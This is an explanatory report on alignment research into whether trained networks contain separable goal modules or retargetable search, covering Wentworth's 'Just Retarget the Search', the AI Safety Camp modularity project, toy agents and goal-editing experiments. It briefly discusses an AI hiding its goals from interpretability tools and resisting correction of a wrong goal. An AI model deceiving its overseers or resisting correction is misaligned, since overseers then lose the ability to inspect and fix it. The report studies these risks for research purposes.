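# Retargetable goal modules: why alignment researchers studied modularity, and what the evidence did to their hopes

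## What is modularity, and who in AI alignment began to study it?

Modularity is the extent to which a system divides into parts, called *modules*, whose pieces interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system. The human heart and liver are separate organs, so a surgeon can replace the liver without redesigning the circulation. If an animal had one organ that did both jobs with the same tissue, a surgeon couldn't repair one function without disturbing the other, and a physiologist would have to understand both functions to understand either one.

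Between 2019 and 2024, a small group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took an interest in modularity. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals into them directly, so what a system pursues is a product of its training. If training nonetheless produced a separable part of the neural network that specifies what the network pursues, people might be able to find that part, inspect it and perhaps replace it. Such a part is called a *goal module*. Whether to expect one depends on how networks develop their internal structure.

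### How selection sets the weights of a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result is the unit's *activation*. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the activation is

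a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the curve. Activations change with every input. The weights stay as they are once training ends, so they must somehow encode any lasting ability or goal that the network has.

Engineers usually set the weights by *gradient descent*. They choose a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly, and use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower it. The training program moves all the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process many times. Each step replaces the weights w with w − α∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights and α sets the size of the step.

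A *genetic algorithm* imitates natural selection and needs no calculus. *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) describes the basic loop. The program holds a population of networks, tests each one on the task and records its score, or fitness. It then makes a new population by slightly altering networks (mutation) or combining them (crossover), and fitter networks are more likely to leave offspring. The loop typically runs for hundreds or thousands of generations.

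In both cases people choose the score but not the weights, which is why researchers call both selection. The puzzle that began this line of research concerned genetic algorithms, but the AI systems people worry about come from gradient descent, and it isn't obvious that lessons carry over. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) gives some theoretical support for thinking they might. It considers a single network whose weights undergo random mutations, each accepted or rejected with a probability that depends on the loss. Averaged over many independent runs, the weights follow the same path as under gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the rule penalises a worse loss. The model has no population or crossover, so it only partly describes the genetic algorithms in the loop above. Any one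 run can also differ a good deal from the average.

### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Béna and Goodman (2021) wrote in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that modularity is like beauty in art: "everyone agrees that it's important, but nobody can say exactly what ..." Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two properties. *Structural modularity* is separation in the wiring, meaning the sizes of the weights between units. *Functional modularity* is separation in what the parts do, so that changing or removing one part affects one ability and leaves the others intact.

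Béna and Goodman tested whether separately wired parts of a network do separate jobs. They built a network with two halves of 100 units each, and gave each half an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one half's digit if both digits were odd or both even, and the other half's digit otherwise. The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit of information (odd or even), and neither had to identify the other's digit. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and measured in three ways how far each half specialised in its own digit.

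The halves did specialise, but on two of the three measures specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections were in place. This corresponds to a value above 0.49 on a standard structural score that runs from 0 to 0.5 for such a network. A network scoring 0.35, which has roughly 18% of its cross-connections and would look quite modular on a wiring diagram, could show little or no specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with smaller halves and a revised set of measures, one of which involved disabling a half. These results show that function can't be inferred from structure alone, but they come from toy networks and don't show how much cross-wiring a large model can have before its parts lose their distinct functions.

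The inference fails in the other direction too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used neuroscience's accepted sign of separate functions, a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part impairs ability A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked at two with nothing in common. One required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, most units took part in both tasks, and disabling the units that seemed most specialised gave a dissociation score of zero.

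Saha and colleagues then looked at combinations of units. The activations of a thousand units are a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can involve all the units. When they searched for groups of directions and disabled those, the score rose to 0.37, or to 0.47 if the directions did not have to be at right angles. So the two tasks did have largely separate machinery, even though hardly any single unit belonged to only one task. Editing a goal requires functional modularity, which may lie in a set of directions that a wiring diagram would not show.

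### Search and inner alignment

When alignment researchers talk about a network's goal, they often have a particular internal arrangement in mind. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described it as an internal search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A *search process* is an internal computation that generates and compares possible plans for reaching a target. A system's behaviour alone doesn't establish that it contains one. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does no searching itself, although the human who designed it did.

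If a trained network does run a search, its target may differ from the one its trainers had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might make its way expertly to the red objects. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective it was trained on and no other. (Choosing a training objective that captures what people want is a further problem, known as outer alignment.)

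The maze agent navigates well but pursues the wrong target, so it is natural to want to correct the target and keep the navigation. To *retarget* a system is to change what it pursues by editing its internals, while leaving its abilities the same. The definition of search doesn't guarantee that this is possible. Hubinger and colleagues specified that their learned optimizer is a network that implements an optimization process, not a subsystem or "subagent" inside it. A network could represent its objective in the same units and weights that it uses for everything else, so the claim that the objective is separate needs its own evidence.

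### From tangled circuits to goals

The research programme started with biology. In 2019 John Wentworth, a theorist of agency who posts on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, published *Evolution of Modularity*, a short post based on a chapter of the biologist Uri Alon's systems biology textbook. Wentworth wrote that organisms are modular at many scales. Protein subunits still work when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and altering particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Biologists can also swap a bacterium's receptor circuits so that it follows a different chemical, which is close to retargeting because the bacterium still swims in the same way. Genetic algorithms copy the logic of evolution but tend to produce circuits that Wentworth called a mess, which raises the question of why their results aren't modular too.

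The contrast predates Wentworth's post. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) reported that simulated evolution towards a constant goal usually produces non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon acquires connections that raise its fitness and blur its modules. Wentworth passed on Alon and Nadav Kashtan's proposed explanation that modules evolve when the task keeps changing but its subtasks stay the same. The post made no connection to AI safety.

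Wentworth made the connection two years later in *Selection Theorems*, published on 28 September 2021, which proposed a research programme of that name. A *selection theorem* is a result about what internal structure a selection process, such as evolution or training, will favour in a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a beginner's guide, illustrates the idea with floor-cleaning robots. One prototype prefers a polished floor until the floor has polish on it, then prefers it without, so it applies and removes polish forever. A designer who keeps discarding robots like this will end up with robots whose preferences are consistent, even if the designer never thought about preferences.

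The best-known existing theorems of this kind, the coherence theorems, show that under certain assumptions an agent will behave as if it were maximising an expected score if no other strategy outperforms it across the board. These theorems constrain the agent's behaviour but do not show whether it contains anything identifiable as the score. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth also named what seemed the main obstacle to progress on inner alignment: researchers had no reliable, general way to look for inner agents by examining the internals of trained systems, and did not even understand what kind of thing to look for.

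A follow-up on 1 October 2021, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, connected modularity to goals. Wentworth was most interested in whether evolved agents have separate modules for their world model, goals and search process. He credited the underlying question, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, to Scott Garrabrant. Wentworth expected the answer to be yes for large evolved agents in sufficiently complex environments, but knew of no general theorem about when selection produces modules.

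A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work part-time on safety research, set out to find one. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a third member who posted as Avery worked with Wentworth as their mentor, and continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). McDougall's sequence page, *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (2022), collects their five posts. The first two, published on 4 April 2022, introduced the project and reviewed biologists' theories of modularity. The later posts listed ten experiments for others to run, asked how modularity should be defined, and examined how the features a network has learned affect how far its weights can shift without hurting performance.

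The wider programme then slowed. About two years after the launch post, the researcher Thomas Kwa commented beneath it that little research on selection theorems had followed, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. Work continued on the neighbouring question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, reported leading a team of six that tried to state those conditions precisely for the first AI Safety Camp of 2024.

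There are now theorems under Wentworth's label. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that an agent whose performance is close to the best possible, averaged over suitable prediction tasks, must carry certain information about its world. One corollary covers tasks that come in separate blocks and establishes a property Nayebi calls "informational modularity". Suppose two past histories call for opposite, confident bets on some test in block i. The share of cases in which the agent's memory confuses two such histories is at most 2δ/(pᵢc), where δ is the agent's average shortfall, pᵢ is the share of tests that come from block i, and c is a constant that grows as the bets become more clear-cut. A good agent therefore has to remember what every block requires. This is much less than Wentworth asked for in 2021, because the bound doesn't restrict where the agent keeps this information.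 A memory that mixes the blocks together could satisfy it as well as one that keeps them separate.

Hopes for reading and changing a network's goal range from the expectation that goals are separate parts by default to the more modest idea that people can read and change goal information even where no module exists. This report examines which of these hopes the evidence supports.

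## What exactly did they hope to do with a separable goal?

McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery drew partly on introspection to make the case for their AI Safety Camp project when they introduced it in April 2022. People who reason abstractly seem to keep what they want somewhat separate from what they believe and the methods they know. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Lisbon and hears that the airport has closed can switch to the train and still want to visit. The content of that wish still depends on the person's beliefs, since "sister" and "Lisbon" are part of their picture of the world.

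The team asked whether goals inside artificial agents are often submodules in this way. It also asked whether, if they aren't, researchers could work out which features of evolution and training favour modularity and use them to make agents develop their goals as submodules. Either way, the goals would be easier to modify and control. If goals are already separate, developers have to find them, but if separation requires special training, developers have to adopt that training, which they may have no other reason to do.

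### A slot for the objective

The team sketched an experiment on the second possibility. They would use reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights according to the rewards it collects, to train an agent to achieve objectives by navigating a small two-dimensional world. The objective would keep changing during training, but every objective would require the same navigation skills. This applies Alon and Kashtan's explanation of modularity, known as *modularly varying goals*, to an agent. The team also considered adding a connection cost, a penalty on the number or length of connections, to further encourage separate parts. They hoped the agent would develop an explicit module into which people could insert objectives.

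The sketch didn't specify how the agent would find out which objective was current. If the trainers feed in a description of the objective, the agent already has an input for its goal, and the experiment can only show what the network does with that input. If they switch objectives without notice, the agent has to track the change in its memory or its weights, and finding a goal module would be more surprising. The team also considered the reverse design, which keeps the goal fixed and varies what the agent must do to achieve it. They called the proposal a vague idea, many months away, and planned to try it only if simpler experiments on modularity worked out.

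They also described how developers might eventually use a goal module. The developers would start with an AI too weak to do real harm or trick the training process, and simple enough to understand with their tools. They would get its goals right by trial and error, then locate the weights that hold those goals and freeze them, so that further training changed only the other weights as the system grew far beyond human ability. They would design this second phase to always favour using the frozen part over developing a new goal elsewhere. The result would be a superintelligent system with the values of the weak, well-understood system it started as.

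The team wrote, "Could that actually work? We highly doubt it". They thought researchers understood agents and selection far too little to outline real alignment strategies, and they told the story to show why they cared about foundations. It relies on developers recognising good values in a weak system, finding every weight that holds them, and controlling what a much more capable system does with a part it might perform better without.

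### Just Retarget the Search

Wentworth, the team's mentor, published a more direct plan on 10 August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The plan is usually called "Just Retarget the Search", after the post's subtitle. The post starts from a pattern someone else had pointed out to Wentworth. People would describe an elaborate alignment scheme, then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, which help work out what a network's internals do. Wentworth argued that people with such tools could skip the scheme and set the AI's target themselves.

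The plan makes two assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. A *natural abstraction* is a low-dimensional summary of part of the world that we should expect many different learners to discover. If most human concepts are natural abstractions, a capable AI will have counterparts of them, and these should include a suitable target, such as a concept of what the user intends. The second assumption is that the AI contains a general-purpose search that can take a new target. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training can produce an internal search, and Wentworth further assumed that this search would be general-purpose.

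A route planner is general-purpose in this sense because its start and end points are inputs, so the same program can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento. While planning the trip to Seattle, it can also call itself with Sacramento as the end point. Wentworth thought this ability to solve subproblems was one reason to expect general search in trained systems.

Given both assumptions, the plan has three steps:

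1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the general-purpose search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve that concept.

The Safety Camp team wanted the goal itself to sit in its own set of weights. Wentworth's plan only needs the search to have an input, which could hold little more than a pointer to a concept that the network stores with the rest of its knowledge. A network could therefore be retargetable without having a real goal module.

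Wentworth wrote that the plan "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", since people overwrite whatever target the model learned in training. Wentworth considered this the plan's main advantage, and complained that rival proposals tend to move the hard part of the problem around without removing it.

Somebody still has to choose the target, which is the outer alignment problem, and Wentworth claimed no progress on it. He did not think the plan was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could cause a catastrophe that nobody gets to correct. Some targets may also be hard to express in the network's own concepts. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values", and expected the first step to be more like composing a sentence in a foreign language than picking a concept from a list.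 People would probably also have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, while the search was only half formed, so that a misaligned system didn't emerge before they had retargeted it.

Either assumption could fail, and Wentworth had an answer for each case. Without natural abstractions, many rival schemes would fail too, because they also rely on interpretability. Without a retargetable search, the system might not be very dangerous. The second answer only works if dangerous intelligence requires that kind of search. A system with a huge stock of specialised tricks and hardly any search might be both dangerous and impossible to retarget.

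Wentworth has kept the plan, but finding the right concept has held it up. *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly statements of research strategy, explains that retargeting needs a reliable translation between the network's concepts and people's. Wentworth considered retargeting with ROME, which edits a fact in a language model by slightly adjusting its weights, but judged that such techniques don't work robustly because they assume in advance which pieces of a network are its natural units of meaning. Researchers have to discover those units by studying the network. *The Plan* (2025) still ends with retargeting the search, although nearly all the work it reports concerns abstraction.

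### An invented agent with 1,000 weights

The following agent is invented, and it is much tidier than anything training is likely to produce. It has 1,000 weights and moves around a grid containing coins and keys. A hundred of its weights hold the target. They receive a signal for the kind of object in a square and return a value, which is 5 for a coin and 1 for a key. The other 900 weights recognise objects, work out how many steps away they are and steer. The agent heads for whichever object has the highest score, where

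score = value − steps away.

Anyone who can *read* the 100 weights knows what the agent will do in grids where nobody has tested it. It will pass up a key for a coin up to three steps further away, but it will take the key if the coin is five steps further.

*Swapping* the weights for a set that gives 5 to keys and 1 to coins makes the agent go after keys. The other 900 weights are unchanged, so it finds its way as well as before, and this is retargeting in the full sense. But the new weights have to fit the old ones. If they came from a separately trained agent, they might be set up to receive the coin signal where this agent sends the key signal, and the swap would then have the opposite of the intended effect. It would be safer to retrain these 100 weights in place while holding the other 900 fixed.

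*Freezing* protects the target while the abilities change. Suppose the trainers enlarge the agent to 10,000 weights so that it can deal with bigger grids, doors and locks. They apply gradient descent to everything except the target:

w_rest ← w_rest − α∇L(w_rest), while w_target stays the same.

Here ∇L(w_rest) is the slope of the loss with respect to the unfrozen weights only. At the end of training, the frozen part still returns 5 for the coin signal, but that signal may no longer stand for coins. If the enlarged agent's recognition changes so that the signal also comes on for brass buttons, the agent will collect buttons even though its target weights haven't changed.

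Things get worse if the target is also encoded elsewhere. Suppose coins always lay beside water during training, and some of the 900 weights came to add 3 to the score of anything beside water. A person reading only the 100 target weights would miss this. After the swap, a key on dry land scores 5 minus its distance, and a coin beside water scores 4 minus its distance (1 for being a coin, plus the hidden 3). The agent now takes the coin whenever it is at least two steps nearer than the key. Without the hidden 3, it would have to be at least five steps nearer.

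Freezing can let the hidden copy take over. Suppose the frozen weights favour keys, but the reward in the second phase slightly favours coins. Gradient descent can't change the frozen weights, so it improves the score by changing the others, and the 3 may grow to 30. Someone inspecting the target would still find a preference for keys, even though the agent now pursues coins. The Safety Camp team had this danger in mind when they specified that the second phase must favour the old goal over new ones.

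Real agents are messier. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) studied an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations, using *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict something from a weighted sum of activations, to predict what the agent would gather or make next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw observation of the game. The activation probes had apparently relied on what was obvious from the agent's situation, and pushing the activations in the directions they had found didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

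In the second attempt, the researcher edited the agent's weights. They trained a copy of the agent on a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, then moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Edits for two different rewards mostly worked when combined. But each set of weights served one specific goal, and the researcher found no common set that could encode an arbitrary goal. They thought that the edits strengthened reflexes, such as going for coal when coal is nearby, and that the agent had no long-range planning to redirect.

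### Six versions of the hope

The term "separable goal" is used for at least six different claims, and each needs its own test. For example, the Craftax result would satisfy someone who hoped only to change what an agent pursues, but not someone who hoped for a search process that takes its target as an input.

| Version of the hope | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
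| 1. Goals are separate parts by default. | Ordinary training regularly leaves a small part whose replacement changes what the network pursues and spares its skills. | Replacing any small part either leaves the goal in place or damages skills along with it. |
| 2. Search is a separate part with an input for its target. | Researchers find a computation that generates and compares plans, give it a new target, and get competent plans for that target. | Capable networks turn out to have no such part, or their search is competent only for the target it acquired in training. |
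| 3. Training conditions can make goals separate. | Networks develop a goal module under varying objectives or a connection cost, and otherwise identical networks without that treatment do not. | The treatment leaves goals as tangled as before, or works only in tiny networks. |
| 4. Module boundaries follow natural abstractions. | Different networks that learn about the same world divide in the same places, and the divisions match concepts people recognise. | The divisions vary from one training run to the next, or recur but match no human concept. |
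| 5. People can freeze a good goal module while the rest of the system grows. | The system becomes much more capable and still acts on the frozen module in situations its smaller ancestor could not handle. | The larger system bypasses the module, or the signals that reach the module change their meaning. |
| 6. People can read and change goal information even where no module exists. | A reading predicts what the network will pursue better than its surroundings do, and an edit changes the pursuit while sparing its skills. | Readings add nothing to what an observer could guess, or edits fail or damage skills. |

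Version 6 is the weaker claim because it doesn't require a module. In the invented agent, the preference for coins could be spread over all 1,000 weights, with no part to cut out. There might still be a direction in activation space, involving every unit a little, along which a push changes the preference from coins to keys. That would be enough to correct a bad goal. But there would be no module to freeze, and without a boundary around the goal information, it is hard to know whether an edit has changed all of it.

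One of the stronger versions can also be true when another is false. The Safety Camp team could believe that special training makes goals separate (version 3) while doubting that they are separate by default. Freezing requires a module, however it arises, but it can fail even if modules are common, for the reasons the coins and buttons illustrate. If goals are separate but their boundaries don't follow natural abstractions, people could perhaps transplant a goal from one network to another but not write a new one, because they wouldn't know what its parts stand for.

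Some of these tests are hard to run because their terms are vague. Wentworth had already asked in 2021 what kind of thing a goal is. A goal might rank states of the world, whole histories, or (as human goals seem to) hidden variables in the agent's own model of the world, and a researcher who expects one of these could overlook another. The second version's central term, "search", is also vague. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that there are clear examples of search, but that people who try to describe the general class soon find they don't know what "search" is. The range of possible search algorithms also seems much wider than the familiar examples suggest, so a researcher who finds no search in a network may have failed to recognise it.

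Theory alone is also unlikely to settle the third version, since even Nayebi's theorem about tasks in separate blocks does not determine where the agent stores its information.

### Can a search keep its skill when its target changes?

The main objection to retargeting appeared in the comments under Wentworth's post. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought the plan was a useful baseline but doubted that the AI systems people worry about would contain the right kind of search. Search takes a lot of computation, and a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating those plans. If all ten of an agent's candidate plans lead to coins, making the final comparison favour keys does little good.

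Wentworth thought Shah was equating search with trying every possibility, and brought up A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, to look in promising places first. At each step A* extends the path whose end point n has the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Shah replied that A* illustrated the problem. To retarget it, people would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and in a powerful system the heuristic would be a large body of knowledge specific to the old goal. Even someone who knew exactly what the AI ought to pursue would have no obvious way to write the new heuristic.

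Wentworth answered that heuristics often depend on the environment and not on the goal. A system can also generate them when it needs them, by dropping some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, so a reasonable heuristic is

h(n) = √((xₙ − x_goal)² + (yₙ − y_goal)²).

This formula takes the exit's position as an input, so when the exit moves, the heuristic changes to match and nothing has to be relearned. Wentworth expected a trained general-purpose search to consist of methods like this one, plus some fixed knowledge of the environment that helps with almost any goal.

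The straight-line rule suits Wentworth's case very well, though. A network trained on one maze with one exit could learn the true distance to that exit from every square. This is a better heuristic than the straight line because it accounts for the walls, and training with that single exit would favour it. But it has no exit coordinates to change, and it is no use for reaching anywhere else.

Another commenter made much the same point with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. If someone told Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board, its search could still work with the new target. But its knowledge of which moves tend to win would no longer speed up the search, and someone would probably have to recompute its whole table of solved endgames. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for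 pawns would take a separate learning process. Losing good heuristics could also make a program enormously slower. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order takes exponentially longer as the list grows, while quicksort, which exploits the structure of the problem, takes only a little more than proportionally longer.

Wentworth largely accepted this for specialised systems but said that such systems wouldn't be general intelligences, which pose most of the risk. The commenter wasn't persuaded that generality solves the problem. People are general intelligences, yet they are far better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. A general AI could be just as uneven, excellent at everything it was trained on but much worse at promoting human values.

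### Only the outermost call

Partway through the exchange, Shah realised that the two of them had been picturing different systems. Shah had imagined one big search with a permanent objective. Because the goal of such a search never changes, gradient descent is likely to fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had imagined a search that the rest of the system uses as a subroutine, calling it repeatedly with different subproblems.

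When the search is a subroutine, Shah found it hard to see what retargeting it would mean, because some part of the system already retargets it all the time. Shah asked whether people would replace that part with a fixed goal. If this didn't cripple the AI, why hadn't gradient descent already done the same thing, with reward as the fixed goal?

Wentworth replied that people should change only the *outermost call*, which starts the process, and let the system set its own subproblems. In the route planner, people would replace "reach Seattle" with "reach Denver" and let the program choose the towns along the way. If every call had to aim at Denver, the program could no longer plan the stages in between. A similar worry came up elsewhere in the comments. Some of a network's searches may look for the truth, such as where a friend is this evening. If people redirected such a search toward a desirable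 outcome, the system would start to believe whatever suited that outcome.

Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly have this architecture and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But Shah expected real systems to be closely adapted to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor role.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone who completely understood an adult's brain, and could edit it, could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected not. Wentworth basically expected so, though he thought the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He pointed out that people take on arbitrary jobs all the time. Within a couple of years, one acquaintance had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth conceded that most people seldom use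 this ability and mostly rely on stored responses. That concession weakens the case for the plan, since humans were the only example of general intelligence both could point to.

Wentworth's replies show that a system can have both a retargetable search and efficient heuristics, but not how much skill survives retargeting in a system that gradient descent has optimised for something else. Reasoning about A* can't settle that, but researchers could test it by retargeting a network and comparing it with a similar network trained on the new target from the beginning. If the retargeted network did much worse, most of its skill was specific to the old goal.

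### Competitiveness, deception and the choice of concept

The participants also disagreed about how much a loss of skill would matter. One argued that people with the tools to retarget one AI could probably retarget all the relevant ones, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The commenter who had raised Stockfish thought that even moderate competition would make the gap in skill important, and compared it to using an older generation of machine-learning methods against rivals with modern ones. Someone also suggested a way to avoid the problem. If people can detect a search and read its target, they could restart training and steer it until the right target appears, rather than edit the target, perhaps stopping each attempt early to save money.

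Researchers who found the search would still need to know which goal to give it and how the agent would encode that goal. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) separates both problems from locating whatever sets the search's target. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update doubted that an AI would have an encoding for the things people care about most. Concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to humans because of how human minds work, in which case an AI with a different design wouldn't necessarily form them.

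Even when the AI has a concept, the concept may be too vague to serve as a target. A critic of the plan compared this to meeting an 18th-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist cares about something real, but "soul" describes it poorly, and there is more than one way to translate the question into modern terms. An AI aimed at a vague concept would also have to choose an interpretation as it learned more, and it might behave well for some time before choosing one that nobody wanted.

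Shah's second reason for preferring other schemes was that they can use imperfect tools. In *debate*, two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. One debater could point out that the other is thinking about synthesising pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of that network. Retargeting can't use such partial understanding because it requires understanding the whole target and the whole search.

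This makes deception a serious difficulty, because a system that is trying to deceive people has a reason to hide its goals from their tools. The plan therefore has to assume that the tools can't be fooled, or that they catch the system before it is able to fool them. One commenter favoured running the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that they would show a target as soon as it formed, but admitted that this seemed very expensive. Another thought that early retargeting might even be permanent, because once a system makes most of its progress through its own thinking, it will try to keep its goal from changing. A goal set correctly by then would stay correct, but a system with a wrong goal would resist correction.

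## Why expect selection to produce separate parts?

Five of the six versions of the hope depend on the network containing some kind of separate part, which selection would have to produce. Wentworth and the Safety Camp team had several informal reasons to expect this. Modular systems might adapt faster when the task changes, selection might find them more easily, and varied environments might favour systems that work out a plan when they need one. Nayebi's theorem about memory adds a more formal argument.

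### Changing one part at a time

The argument from adaptation comes from biology. Wagner and Altenberg (1996) discussed the fly gene *eyeless*. Changing the gene's expression alters how the eye relates to the rest of the body, but not how the parts of the eye relate to one another. A genome organised like this can vary one organ without affecting the others much, so evolution should find improvements more easily.

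The Safety Camp team restated this as a claim about search. Suppose training has found weights that do perfectly on one task, and then the task changes. In a tangled network, almost any weight might have to change, so the optimiser has to search as many dimensions as there are weights. If the network is modular and the new task affects only one module with a tenth of the weights, the optimiser has to search only a tenth as many dimensions.

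How much faster a modular network adapts depends on the optimiser. With ten possible settings per weight, blind trial and error faces 10¹⁰⁰ combinations for a network of 100 weights, but only 10¹⁰ for a module of ten. Near a minimum, the running time of gradient descent depends instead on the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. The team guessed, without proof, that this ratio grows at a rate somewhere between the square root of the number of weights and the number itself. If so, the modular network would adapt between three and ten times faster. The team expected a bigger advantage far from a minimum, where the optimiser can get stuck.

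The estimate also assumes that the optimiser leaves the other nine-tenths of the weights alone, which gradient descent doesn't do. Suppose a network's answer is the product of two modules' outputs, p and q, and each output should be 1. The first module is already right (p = 1), but the second is wrong (q = 0.2). If the loss is (pq − 1)², its slope is −0.32 for p and −1.6 for q. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises q to 0.36, but it also moves p away from its correct value, to 1.032.

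A commenter suggested that several small networks should be easier to train than one large one. Bushnaq replied that the optimiser gets only the combined loss, so it will alter a module that already works. He still thought the idea had some merit. A thousand weights have about 500,000 pairs that could interact, and a billion weights have about 5 × 10¹⁷. Perhaps an optimiser can handle that many interactions only by setting most of them to zero. In that case, very large networks would be modular and tiny ones would not, whatever tasks they learned.

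### Which task changes count as modular?

The papers that proposed modularly varying goals had not defined a modular change, so the team wrote its own definition. A change from loss L₁ to loss L₂ is modular if, among networks with many more weights than they need, one reaches the lowest possible loss on L₁, another reaches the lowest possible loss on L₂, and the two have identical weights except inside a single module. The existence of such a pair doesn't imply that selection will find either network.

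A commenter pointed out that spare weights make the definition far too broad. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights but 100 are enough for either task. N₁ can do the first task with 100 weights, and N₂ can do the second with the same 100, while the other 900 do nothing in either network. The two networks then differ only in those 100 weights, so the change counts as modular even if the tasks are as unrelated as playing chess and recognising birdsong.

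The commenter considered two fixes. The definition could count a change as more modular if it requires fewer weights, but that would mostly measure how difficult the easier task is. Or it could discard idle weights before comparing the networks, but "idle" would need a definition that people can't exploit. Bushnaq accepted the objection and thought the second fix more promising. Someone replied that a module's relevance could be judged by how much information it shares with the network's output.

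The team found a more serious problem in its own reasoning. A modular network may need to change only a tenth of its weights, but some tangled network might need to change even fewer. Consider an invented network whose output is

(1 − s)·A(x) + s·B(x),

where A(x) and B(x) are the right answers to two tasks and s is a single weight. The other 999 weights compute both answers in one hopeless tangle. Moving s from 0 to 1 switches the network from one task to the other, which is about as fast as adaptation can get.

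Networks like this might be very rare, and selection would not favor them if the task changed only once. But alternating between the same two tasks hundreds of times selects for whatever handles that particular switch best. After failing to reproduce the best-known experiment on changing tasks, the team admitted that it wished it had seriously considered this earlier. The weight s also wouldn't be much use for retargeting, because it selects between two trained tasks and can't specify a third.

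The team proposed to solve this by drawing tasks at random from a large set with the same subtasks and never repeating one. For instance, a network could look at two handwritten digits, M₁ and M₂, and report aM₁ + bM₂. The trainers would keep changing a and b, and the network would get information about them only through the loss. Because no change of task would recur, the network could not be tuned to a particular change, and only a network with reusable digit recognisers should adapt quickly. The team recognised that the optimiser might instead fail to learn under these conditions.

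The adaptation argument also predicts where modules should be absent. Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* gives the example of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine. The demands on a ribosome hardly ever vary, and although it has pieces, most of them have no obvious function of their own. Similarly, an agent trained on one reward throughout may use its skills in many combinations, but its goal never changes, so selection for faster adaptation would not favour keeping the goal separate. The argument therefore supports the hope that special training can separate goals (version 3) and counts against the hope that goals are separate by default (version 1).

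### Modules along the wrong lines

Altenberg, co-author of the 1996 paper, later argued in *Modularity in Evolution* (2005) that the advantage depends on an "alignment" between the ways organisms vary and the directions in which selection rewards change, not on modularity itself. Modularity may make alignment easier to achieve, but it isn't sufficient.

Altenberg (2017), in *Probing the axioms of evolutionary algorithm design*, supports this with a model by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the model, an organism's traits are the coordinates of a point, and its fitness depends on how far that point is from the ideal one. A mutation moves the point in a random direction. If the move is small enough, it has about a 50% chance of bringing the organism closer to the ideal, whether it affects one trait or all of them. So mutations that affect few traits are no more likely to help than mutations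 that affect many.

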